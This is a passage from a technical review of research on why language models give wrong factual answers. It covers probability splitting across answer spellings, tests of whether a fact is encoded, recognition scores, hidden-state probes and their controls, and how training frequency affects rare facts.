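| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.45 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.65 |

If the ratio is above 1, the wrong token is more probable than all the correct ones combined, so adding them up would not put the true answer first. In the two smallest Llama base models, the median ratio is about 1, so the true answer has the larger total in roughly half of these errors. In the large tuned models, one token already has nearly all of the correct answer's probability, and the wrong token is usually much more probable than that token.

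The Saint Basil example, with a top share of 0.49 and a ratio of 0.62, has more severe splitting and a larger lead for the true answer than the median case for any of the 18 models. Decoding over grouped spellings corrected only 5.7% of these errors in the base Llama-3.1-70B, or about 12 of the 3,000 questions, and 2.4% in the tuned version.

The paper's main evidence for splitting is a comparison of 128 errors with a wrong first token and 840 correct answers, all from the tuned Qwen3.5-9B and all with a concept mass of at least 0.2. The most probable correct token averaged 0.26 in the errors and 0.78 in the correct answers. In this model, the true answer mostly lost because it had less total probability, and splitting played a small part. An appendix gives the average concept mass as about 0.26 in the errors and 0.79 in the correct answers, which contradicts Yeom and colleagues' initial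 description of the same amount of probability spread more thinly.

Base and tuned models differ most clearly in the probability they give the wrong token. In base models of very different sizes it stays near 0.3, going from 0.26 in the smallest Llama to 0.33 in the largest. In the tuned versions it rises from 0.33 to 0.49, and in tuned Qwen models from 0.31 to 0.57. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), which measures the effective number of plausible next tokens in base and tuned Llama models, is consistent with this. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which includes that work, reports that post-training sharply concentrates probability early in the output. A false answer in a base model is therefore more likely than one in a tuned model to lead by a modest margin, so it makes sense to add up the spellings before looking for a deeper cause.

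### When the answer starts right and then diverges

About 80% of the errors that pass the threshold begin with an accepted first token. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers "Adam Levine" when the correct answer is Adam Smith. All the probability on "Adam" counts towards Smith, even if the model would continue with "Levine". Suppose that a model gives "Adam" a probability of 0.60 and, after "Adam", gives "Levine" 0.90 and "Smith" 0.02 (invented figures). The concept mass is 0.60, but the probability of "Adam Smith" is 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012.

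Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, yet their subtitle says that larger models "Misfire Despite Knowing the Answer". *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) uses a similar sum over first tokens but claims only to measure the probability that the next token begins one of the listed forms.

The problem also affects errors well above the threshold. For the tuned Qwen3.5-9B, the paper's figures imply that 262 of the 667 qualifying errors had a concept mass of 0.8 or more, and that 31% of all answers in that range were wrong. Such errors would be strange if the model really gave the true answer a probability of at least 80%, but wrong answers that begin the same way as the right one could easily produce them. The published procedure does not mention removing articles, so an accepted name such as "The Beatles" would make "The" count as the start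 of the right answer.

Yeom and colleagues also check the second token and find that it too fits an accepted name in 59% of the diverging errors in the base Llama-3.1-70B and 83% in the tuned version. They conclude that the models commit early to a wrong phrase, and give examples such as "George Washington Carver" for George Washington and "New York Times" for New York. But both outputs contain the accepted name, so they should pass the paper's own substring test. Some of the other cases may be correct answers in a wording the list lacks. "Saint Basil Cathedral", for instance, would not match "Saint Basil's Cathedral". Anyone repeating the measurement should read a sample of these outputs before calling them errors of recall.

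A test with longer answers is also inconclusive. When the tuned Qwen3.5-9B answered in full sentences, the average concept mass at the answer's position for wrong responses was 0.77 according to the main text, but near zero throughout according to an appendix.

### Totals for whole answers

Even without shared openings, a probability of 0.2 on the true answer would be a low threshold for saying that a model knew it. A calibrated model that is unsure would make many errors while giving the true answer a probability of 0.2. Some of that probability may also come from guessing a common answer, and the swapped-subject control can estimate how much.

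Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, group whole answers, so Adam Smith and Adam Levine count as different answers. They sample 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, use another language model to group those with the same meaning, and take each group's share of the samples as its probability. Base models were well calibrated on these probabilities in nearly all the experiments where they answered without first writing out their reasoning, including those on TriviaQA.

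Post-trained models were often overconfident, but the kind of training seems to matter. A version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned only on example responses was better calibrated than one also trained on preferences between responses. If this holds for other models, the sharper wrong answers in Yeom and colleagues' tuned models may come more from preference training than from learning to follow instructions.

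Sampling can easily miss an answer with a small total probability. One with a total of 1% has about a 60% chance of never appearing in 50 draws. When the true answer is known, adding up the full probability of every accepted name is more precise. Using the same stopping point for each name keeps any probability from being counted twice. The total for the leading false answer has to be computed the same way before the two can be compared.

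## Testing whether the model holds the fact at all

When a model ranks the true answer third, it may hold the fact or may have made a lucky guess, and even properly adding up the probabilities of the answer's different spellings doesn't show which. Comparing the model's top answers with those it gives for other subjects helps, but a model can also hold a fact when the true answer ranks too low to be listed. Researchers therefore test whether the model shows knowledge of the fact on a task easier than answering a bare question. An easier task also gives the model more ways to pass without holding the fact, so a pass is weak evidence without a control.

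### Completing the original passage

One way to help the model is to restore the text in which it would have met the fact. For Ilse Marrant, the invented composer from Graz, that means feeding the model an encyclopedia article about her up to the words "was born in" and checking whether it goes on with "Graz". Calderon and colleagues built a question set called WikiProfile around this idea. It covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, with ten questions for each:

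- Two questions test encoding, that is, whether the weights store the fact. In one, the model continues the passage. In the other, a question replaces the passage's last sentence.
- Four questions test recall and leave the passage out. Two wordings ask the direct question, where Oasis played its first gig, and two ask the reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.
- Four questions repeat the recall questions as multiple choice, with three wrong options each.

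The version with a question is for post-trained models, which are better at answering questions than at continuing documents. Continuing the passage suits a base model, because it was pretrained to continue text.

For each question q, Calderon and colleagues sampled eight answers, had another language model grade them, and computed

g(q) = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

They count a fact as encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions, and as known if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four recall questions.

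They tested 13 models. The nine commercial ones, from the GPT and Gemini families, are post-trained. The other four are Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The paper's main text doesn't say whether these were base versions, but every prompt instructed the model to answer concisely, which suggests they weren't.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 26–34% according to its results. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. Most of a small base model's errors may therefore not be failures of recall.

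Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two questions, but it must pass all four questions to count as knowing it. If a model had a 0.9 probability of passing each question, independently of the others, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%, even though the questions are equally hard. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the effect must be smaller than this. But part of the gap is real, since GPT-5 failed the direct questions alone for 17.1% of the facts it encoded.

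The gap between encoding and recall was wider for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Among the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. The other frontier models showed the same pattern, while smaller models such as Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters also encoded far fewer of the rare facts. All these facts come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour in training text. Models may do worse on facts found only on an obscure web page.

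Calderon and colleagues compared question wordings close to the source text with more natural ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. The tests compared whole distributions of scores, so some facts could have gained from a new wording while others lost. The result therefore may not contradict the older finding that BERT changed its answer when "developed" became "created".

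### Whether the passage gives the answer away

A model could pass the encoding test by working out the answer from the passage. The passages have a median length of 100 words. Calderon and colleagues kept the answer out of them, did not let the models reason before answering, and used another model to reject answers it judged easy to guess. But they also required each passage to leave only one possible answer, so the passages must contain clues. If Marrant's article mentions her lessons at the music school in the capital of Styria, a model that knows Austrian geography can write "Graz" without having learned anything about her. Larger models use such clues better, so inference may account for some of the improvement from 15% to 77% within the Gemma family.

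Passages about events that happened after the model's training data ends would provide a control. The model can't have stored those facts, so its success rate would show how often the clues are enough on their own. Changing Marrant's name in her article would be a weaker control, because a model that had memorised the article might recognise it anyway.

The test can also miss a stored fact, for instance if the model learned it from a different text. One result suggests that this is rare for facts the model can use: in fewer than 0.5% of cases, a model knew a fact without reasoning but failed the test for encoding it. This comparison can't detect facts that the model stores but cannot recall, which matter most here.

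### Asking in reverse

A model can fail a question because the question runs in the opposite direction from the training text. Berglund, Tong and colleagues described this in 2024 as the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to answer what B is. Training on "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" teaches a model to predict "Boardwalk" after "Oasis", but doesn't directly train it to predict "Oasis" after "Boardwalk". Some researchers attribute the failure to this left-to-right objective, and others to training text that mostly states a fact in one order.

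The failure was almost total in Allen-Zhu and Li's synthetic experiments but much milder in WikiProfile, perhaps because web text states many facts in both directions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones, and 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. But with multiple-choice options, nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

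The multiple-choice result is good evidence that the model holds the fact in some form, but not that it has a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. Once "Oasis" is among the options, a model can use the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one, but the result doesn't require that.

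When a base model answers wrongly, it makes sense to ask in both directions before concluding that the fact is missing. Its training data may have mentioned Marrant only in a sentence that began with Graz. But a reverse question needs a unique answer, and "Which composer was born in Graz?" has several.

A smaller hint is the start of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* puts the answer's first token in the prompt and has the model produce the rest. If the model is given "Saint" and completes the name of the right cathedral, it may have held the fact all along. But some names can be completed without knowing the fact. Given the first syllable of "Mürzzuschlag", almost any model that knows the town will write the rest, whichever composer the question is about. To control for the effect of a hint, the paper also uses incorrect starts that belong to the same type of answer and have a similar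 prior probability. Supplying the correct start for a different subject would be another useful check.

### Asking whether a proposed answer is right

In a recognition test, the prompt contains a question, a complete candidate answer, and a request to label the answer true or false. It ends where the label should come, and the score, usually called P(True), is the probability of "True" as the next token. The method comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which showed that models can estimate the probability that their own answers are correct.

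A model's yes-or-no answers can be useless even when the probabilities behind them are informative. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave models 1,200 proposed conclusions from logical premises, half of them valid, and asked whether each one followed. The post-trained Qwen3-0.6B answered yes every time because its logit for "YES" was always higher than its logit for "NO". But the gap between the two tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. This means that a randomly chosen valid conclusion had an 88.7% chance of having a larger gap than a randomly chosen invalid one, where guessing would give 50%. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

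The base version of the same model also answered yes almost every time, although its AUC was 0.91. The base Qwen3-4B did not favor yes and judged 91.4% of the conclusions correctly. In these models, at least, the tendency to say yes arose before post-training and disappeared in the larger one. Four worked examples in the prompt also removed it from the small post-trained model, raising its accuracy to about 82%.

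These logic questions have their premises in the prompt, so they don't test stored facts, but the remedy should still apply to them. Someone testing Marrant's birthplace can ask about Graz, Vienna and Prague separately and compare how much higher "yes" scores than "no" for each city. If the differences are 3.1, 2.4 and 1.9 (invented figures), the model answers "yes" for all three cities but ranks Graz first. A general bias towards "yes" raises all three differences by about the same amount, so it doesn't change their order.

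Using arbitrary letters as labels can also make a test fail when the model could have judged the answer. When Villuri and colleagues had the post-trained Qwen3-4B answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, its AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The model was separating valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but with the letters swapped.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a related mistake in lm-polygraph, a library for estimating how uncertain language models are. The library's prompt offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", but its default version of P(True) measures the probability of the word "True" at a position where the model outputs something else. On 500 TriviaQA questions, the words "True" and "False" had a median probability of at most 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ at that position in three Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-4B, which is normally the name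 of the post-trained version, the score had an AUC of 0.185, so it ranked wrong answers above right ones most of the time. Printing the most probable tokens at the scoring position is enough to catch this mistake.

A recognition test may also measure how plausible a claim sounds. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models during pretraining with worked examples that were obviously true or obviously false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were either common misconceptions or surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training went on, the models' answers alternated between matching what was true and matching what sounded true. Two checkpoints of the same base model can therefore classify a surprising truth differently, and the later one isn't necessarily more accurate. Including some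 surprising truths in the worked examples should make the task clearer.

### Verification comes before generation

Recognition is useful because models can often verify a fact they cannot produce, a difference known as the generation–verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this gap develops in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They trained eight existing models, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, on these sentences. The training text contained no questions.

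After each pass through the text, Davidson and colleagues asked the models to name the cure, and also asked whether the right drug was the cure and whether a wrong drug was. All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a while, verification was well above chance while generation was close to zero. The gap closed with more training for most models, though a small Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss fell steadily throughout and didn't show when the gap opened or closed.

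Davidson and colleagues then continued training the models on unrelated facts. The models' accuracy at generating the invented facts collapsed, while their accuracy at verifying them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models. If pretraining works the same way, a base model that was trained on Marrant's birthplace early on may have lost the ability to produce it but kept the ability to recognise it.

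That is a big assumption. Davidson and colleagues added the facts to already pretrained models, and they acknowledge that no one has tested the result directly at the scale of pretraining. They also told the models to reason before answering, which helps a verifier more than a single probability does. The two accuracies also have different baselines, because someone guessing at random would verify half the claims correctly but almost never produce "Hoibalbali".

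The most important problem with using verification to test for truth is that a model can keep accepting an answer after training has replaced it. Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and trained the models again. When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one and almost never the old one, but they accepted both when asked to verify them. No training sentence stated that the old answer was wrong, so the models were not taught to reject it.

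A simple explanation for this result is that verification partly measures whether the answer appeared with the subject in the training data. If so, a base model will accept a false birthplace that a hundred websites copied, and it may also accept the true one from two scholarly articles. Accepting Graz would then show that the claim was in the training data, which is useful evidence that the model isn't missing the fact, but not that the model treats the true answer differently from a false one it was also trained on.

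Post-trained commercial models show a similar pattern with real facts. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for half of a sample of basketball games from around 2013. When shown one score at a time, it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. At those rates, if it judged one correct and one incorrect score for the same game, it would accept only the correct one about 70% of the time and both about 10% of the time. On weekly music charts, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later. A recognition test should include the false answer that outranked the truth, because a model can reject an unrelated candidate even if it doesn't contain the fact.

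Recognizing a fact and answering an open question about it may rely on different parts of the network, which could explain why a model can do one but not the other. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports, based on experiments with the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, that models store facts from pretraining partly separately for different task formats. If so, a model could pass a recognition test even if the part of the network it uses for open questions doesn't hold the fact.

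### Scoring answers from the hidden states

A fact could also be present in the hidden states without affecting any verdict the model gives. To look for such facts, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden states and compared its scores with scores based on output probabilities. For each question, they computed K, the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher. They count a fact as fully known if K = 1. They say a model has hidden knowledge if its average K is significantly higher with an internal score, such as the probe's, than with any score based on output probabilities.

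Researchers tested three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they collected the answer from greedy decoding and 1,000 sampled answers, and another language model marked which were correct. For 64% of the questions, the recorded answer was not among those collected, so they added it.

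Training the probe took four steps:

1. On a separate set of about 2,000 questions, find those that the model answers correctly by greedy decoding. The model probably knows these facts.
2. Use the greedy answer as the correct example, and sample at a high temperature until a wrong answer appears.
3. Feed the question with each of the two answers into the model, record the hidden state, and train a linear classifier to tell correct from incorrect.
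4. Do this for every layer and keep the layer that works best on a further set of questions.

The first step keeps the labels meaningful. If the model didn't hold a fact, its hidden state could not reflect which answer was correct, and the probe would have to learn something other than correctness.

The comparison used three output scores: the product of the token probabilities, their geometric mean, and P(True). In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the probe had a higher average K than the best of these, with an average relative gap of 40%. If an output score ranked half the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would put the probe at 70%. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best output score, which agrees with the finding that models verify better than they generate. The definition refers to "any score", but no one can test every score, and a better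 output score could narrow the gap.

In the most extreme cases, the model almost never produced the answer that the probe ranked first. All 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. When Gekhman and colleagues added the recorded answer to the list, the probe still ranked it above every incorrect one for 9% of the questions. The share was 7.2% when they also required the answer's probability to be below 0.01. An answer that never appears in 1,000 draws probably has a probability below 0.3%, so both a ranked list of modest length and repeated sampling would probably miss it.

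The paper's worked example is less convincing. The question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, apparently because BMW makes an engine called the B58, and "Volvo" only 0.012. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above four wrong answers. But those two are the only candidates that repeat a word from the question, so a rule that rewarded repetition would have produced the same ranking. The probe scored them only 0.465 and 0.080, so with the usual threshold of 0.5 it would have rejected every answer on the list.

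### Whether the probe supplies the knowledge

A probe has its own weights, so training might teach it the facts it is meant to detect in the model. Gekhman and colleagues rule out the simplest form of this problem by removing the test questions from the probe's training data. A linear classifier trained on 2,000 other questions cannot have learned from them who makes a particular bus.

The probe could still learn what correct answers generally look like. The correct examples came from greedy decoding and the incorrect ones from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce stranger text. Gekhman and colleagues also added recorded answers, which are tidy names from a database. A probe that had only learned to prefer tidy names might rank one of them first. There is no evidence that this happened, but several controls can test for it.

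Hewitt and Liang introduced the best-known control in 2019. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe with 90% accuracy on the real labels and 55% on the random ones has a selectivity of 35 points. If it reaches 85% on the random labels, the selectivity is only 5 points, and the probe is flexible enough to learn almost anything. For questions about record companies, the random labels could come from a coin toss that marks each company as "correct" or "incorrect" in every question where it appears. A probe that predicts these marks well on new questions about the same companies has memorised names. If no answer appears in both the training and the test questions, the probe can't predict the random labels, and this control is of little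 use.

Another control trains a classifier only on features a reader can see in the text. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions to logical arguments and trained probes to predict which were correct. For the post-trained Qwen3-4B, a classifier that used ten visible features, such as length and completeness, beat the probe, with an AUC of 0.947 against 0.818. The model's wrong conclusions were often fragments, which made them recognizable from the text alone. Short names have fewer such features, but the comparison takes little work.

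Villuri and colleagues also compared probes with the difference between the "YES" and "NO" logits. In their yes-or-no task, the probe's AUC was higher than the logit difference's by 0.076 for the post-trained Qwen3-0.6B, but by only 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter version. They conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. For facts, that conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. Gekhman and colleagues included P(True), which carries much the same information, and still found a gap in all three models. For a base model, it makes sense to start with a score that needs no training and train a probe only if that score fails.

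A probe may also be detecting how hard a question is. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested this by training probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. If another model's states predict success just as well, the probe is probably detecting the question's difficulty rather than something specific to the model being tested. These probes were given only the question, without an answer, so the control would need to be adapted before it could be used to check a ranking of candidate answers.

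The most direct control uses facts that the model cannot have learned. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with OLMo 2-Instruct, a family of post-trained models whose training text is public. It compares multiple-choice questions written from passages in that text with questions about events after the models' release. The table gives linear-probe scores in percent, with no worked examples in the prompt.

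| Model size | Academic text, seen | Web text, seen | News quiz, unseen | Current events, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 80.2 | 83.3 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| 13B | 76.2 | 82.5 | 50.8 | 59.5 |
| 32B | 71.3 | 78.3 | 50.6 | 51.1 |

If the probes had supplied the knowledge themselves, they should have done about as well on the unseen facts. The drop suggests that they depend on something the models learned from the text. But the comparison is imperfect. To remove events that the models could have anticipated, Ye and colleagues dropped every question that any of the three models answered correctly even once in 11 attempts, which probably lowered the scores. The seen and unseen questions also came from different kinds of sources. And with five worked examples in the prompt, the 32B probe scored 70.3 on the unseen current events, so some of its success doesn't depend on the model having seen the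 fact.

Ye and colleagues also found traces of very rare facts. For entities whose names appeared exactly once in the training text, the probes reached about 84%, while the models answered only 54% of the questions correctly. These figures measure different things, so the difference between them is not the share of facts the models hold but fail to recall.

Even a probe that passes all these controls does not necessarily detect truth. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something from its weights. A model can produce a false answer that is strongly associated with the subject through nearly the same internal steps as a true one. If the training text often mentioned Marrant together with Vienna, a probe might score Vienna highly for the same reason that the model does. The test would then fail to detect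 that the model holds the correct fact, in the kind of error the test is meant to explain.

A low probe score is weak evidence that the model lacks a fact. As *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, it shows only that a linear classifier could not read the property at the chosen point in the network. A different layer, token position or kind of classifier might succeed. Tracking the correct answer layer by layer is a separate method, more useful for explaining why the model ranks a false answer above it than for testing whether the model holds the fact.

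### Evidence from base models

No one seems to have published a repetition of Gekhman and colleagues' measurement on base models. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested grammar in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-0.6B, asking which person in a sentence an unstated subject refers to. The base model answered 59.4% of the items correctly, while a probe reached 93.8%. The instruction-tuned model answered 51.0% correctly, while a probe reached 83.3%. The gap was slightly larger before post-training, at 34 percentage points compared with 32 after.

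Together with the yes-or-no results for base Qwen3 models, this makes it likely that base models can also contain more than they express. But in both experiments the models are small and the answer follows from text in the prompt. Neither experiment shows how often a base model stores a fact such as a birthplace and ranks a false answer above it. The 40% gap and the 7.2% of questions with an answer the model practically never samples have been shown only for instruction-tuned models.

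One could repeat the method on a base model, but the prompts would need worked examples, both for the answers and for P(True), and each answer would need a fixed stopping point. The main obstacle is scale, since every question requires about 1,000 samples and a judgement on each. For a single wrong answer, starting with the original passage and a comparison of yes-or-no scores is more practical, repeating both with swapped subjects, as for the candidate lists. If Graz fails every test, "missing" is a reasonable working label, though the tests can give the false negatives listed in the last column.

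| Test | What it needs | Main false positive | Main false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the original passage | A source text, cut off before the answer | Clues in the passage let the model infer the answer | The model learned the fact from a different text |
| Asking in reverse | A question with only one correct answer | The model guesses a well-known subject | The training text gave the fact only in the other order |
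| Completing the answer from its first token | A way to fix the start of the output | The start of the name determines the rest | A more common name begins the same way |
| Multiple choice | Wrong options that are as plausible as the right one | The model eliminates weak options | The model mixes up the letters |
| Judging a proposed answer | The probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the right position | The model accepts any claim that is familiar or sounds true | The model gives every candidate the same verdict |
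| Probe | Hidden states and a set of labelled questions | The probe has learned what correct answers usually look like | The information is in another layer or not linearly readable |

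## How common answers displace rare ones in training

A base model can pass some of these tests for Marrant's birthplace and still rank Vienna first. One possible explanation is that the training text mentions far more composers born in Vienna than in Graz, so the model may learn which cities usually follow "The composer ... was born in" and give too little weight to the composer's name. Liu and colleagues consider this imbalance the core source of factual errors.

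### What it costs to ignore the subject

Their argument starts from two facts with the same relation p. The text states the common one, (s₁, p, o₁), ξ₁ times and the rare one, (s₂, p, o₂), ξ₂ times. Liu and colleagues write the training goal as making this sum large:

ξ₁ × P(o₁ given s₁ and p) + ξ₂ × P(o₂ given s₂ and p)

If ξ₁ is much larger than ξ₂, a model can do almost as well by ignoring the subject and learning only P(o given p), the probability of the object given the relation. It then answers o₁ for both subjects. In the paper's shoe example, which has 1,000 sentences about red Brand A shoes and one about blue Brand B shoes, always answering "red" is correct 1,000 times out of 1,001.

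The sum leaves out the logarithm in the real training loss, under which a model that was certain of "red" would have an infinite loss on the blue sentence. The best a model can do without looking at the brand is to give "red" a probability of 1000/1001 and "blue" 1/1001. Its loss on the colour word, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is then:

- about 0.001 on each Brand A sentence
- ln 1001, or about 6.9, on the Brand B sentence
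- about 0.008 on average over all 1,001 sentences

A model that used the brand could bring all of these close to zero. Ignoring the brand would barely raise the overall training loss, even though the model gets Brand B badly wrong.

A model that can tell the brands apart can avoid this mistake despite the imbalance, because the two terms in the sum concern different prompts and it can raise both probabilities to 1. Training updates also move it in that direction. Each sentence raises the logit of the colour that occurs, in proportion to one minus that colour's probability, and lowers the other logits in proportion to their probabilities. In the brand-blind model, the thousand red sentences together push the logit of "blue" down by 1000 × 1/1001, and the single blue sentence pushes it up by 1000/1001. These pushes cancel in weights that respond to every shoe sentence, but weights that respond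 only to Brand B receive just the upward push, so with enough passes through the text the model should learn the exception.

Something else must therefore stop a real model from learning the rare answer. The model may have too little capacity, so training uses the weights for whatever lowers the loss most, and learning a fact stated only once lowers it very little. The updates that raise the rare answer's probability may be so infrequent that other training undoes each one before the next. Or similar facts may interfere with each other, because the same weights respond to many composers and an update for one changes the answers for others.

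### The common answers come first

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this process from the start of training. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthplace and an employer, and trained 44-million-parameter language models on biographies of these people. They then tested each person's facts in sentence patterns absent from that person's training biographies. Their "no knowledge" baseline was the loss expected from a model that had learned how common each birthplace is but nothing about individuals.

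The models quickly reached this baseline, so they learned P(o given p) first. They then plateaued for a long time before they began to learn about individuals. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

The cause seems to lie in attention, the part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later positions. In the first phase, the models attended little to the name when predicting the attribute, but this attention grew during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues then trained new models with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed the plateau, and these new models had no plateau. Patterns copied from very early in training slowed learning more than untrained patterns did.

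This gives some support to Liu and colleagues' claim that models attend too much to the relation and too little to the subject. Their main text presents no attention measurements. However, the order of events differs from the one they describe. In their account, a model degrades from predicting the object from both subject and relation, P(o given s and p), to predicting it from the relation alone, P(o given p). These models started with P(o given p) and later improved on it. A rare fact may therefore rank below the common answer because the model never moved far enough away from that answer, rather than because it returned to it.

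The same experiments show that imbalance can help. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau became shorter, presumably because the network learned to look people up from the frequent names. Moderate imbalance worked best, and once the plateau had ended, the network took longer to learn about the rarest people. But Zucchet and colleagues varied how often each person appeared, not how common each answer was, so they did not test the kind of imbalance that favours Vienna.

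As soon as the models learned about the people in the training text, they also began to make confident mistakes about people who were not in it. They no longer fell back on the overall distribution of answers. If larger models behave the same way, a model that lacks a fact won't always give the most common answer, and may instead give a wrong answer specific to the person's name.

### Forgetting between exposures

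How often a fact must appear in training depends on how quickly the model forgets it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this forgetting in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two base models whose training text and intermediate checkpoints are public. The researchers resumed pretraining from these checkpoints and inserted 120 passages about fictional entities. They inserted some passages once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time.

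Each exposure to a passage raised the log probability of its facts, but the gain then faded. In OLMo-7B, every tenfold increase in steps since the last exposure removed a further 14% to 26% of the gain. Word-for-word repetition gave larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains generally faded faster. OLMo-7B gained more per exposure than OLMo-1B, while later pretraining checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones.

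Chang and colleagues therefore propose a "learnability threshold". If a fact recurs at intervals longer than the threshold, the model loses each gain before the next and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. If the forgetting curves for OLMo-7B are extended to zero, a gain disappears completely after between 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens. With a threshold of 100 billion tokens, Marrant's birthplace would have to appear about 15 times, evenly spaced, in a training run of 1.5 trillion tokens.

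That number is uncertain. Chang and colleagues followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the insertions ended, so the estimates extrapolate more than tenfold beyond the data. They also caution that the real threshold may differ from the estimates and vary between facts. Ye and colleagues used probes on post-trained models to study entities named only once in the training text, and their results suggest that some trace of a single exposure can last. That trace may still be too weak to rank the true answer first. Chang and colleagues did not measure this, because they tracked the probability of the true answer but not of its competitors.

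Zucchet and colleagues also found evidence of interference. When they trained their models further on new people, the models lost much of the information they had stored about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before learning much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network without attention layers showed the same forgetting, which suggests that the new facts had overwritten the stored associations themselves. Mixing old biographies into the new training text reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. Pretraining mixes topics far more thoroughly, so the effect there is probably weaker.

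### Counting mentions in the training text

If rare exposure is the problem, models should answer better when the training text mentions a fact more often. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The base model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were ten such documents, and over 55% when there were 10,000.

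On another question set, people given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so models' trouble with rare facts did not come from badly posed questions. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the model had learned the answers from those documents. The document counts are rough, because only a third of a sample of 300 matched documents contained enough information to answer the question.

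The result also fits the capacity explanation, because larger BLOOM models did better on rare facts. But performance improved slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated the trend and estimated that a model would need something like a quadrillion parameters to do well on these facts.

None of this evidence shows that common answers displace rare ones, because a model that had never learned the rare facts would produce the same curve. The retraining experiment removed support for the true answers. A test of displacement would instead keep the sentences about Graz and remove those about Vienna.

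*Popular but Wrong* comes closer to measuring competition. On questions about films and songs, how often the question's subject and the answer occurred together best predicted accuracy, with partial correlations of up to 0.39. Accuracy was also higher when those joint mentions made up a larger share of all mentions of the subject. Ten mentions of Marrant with Graz may therefore help the model more if she is rarely mentioned without Graz. The pattern did not hold for basketball players' birthplaces, which rarely appeared alongside the players' names. The analysis covers Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B but does not specify whether they were base versions.

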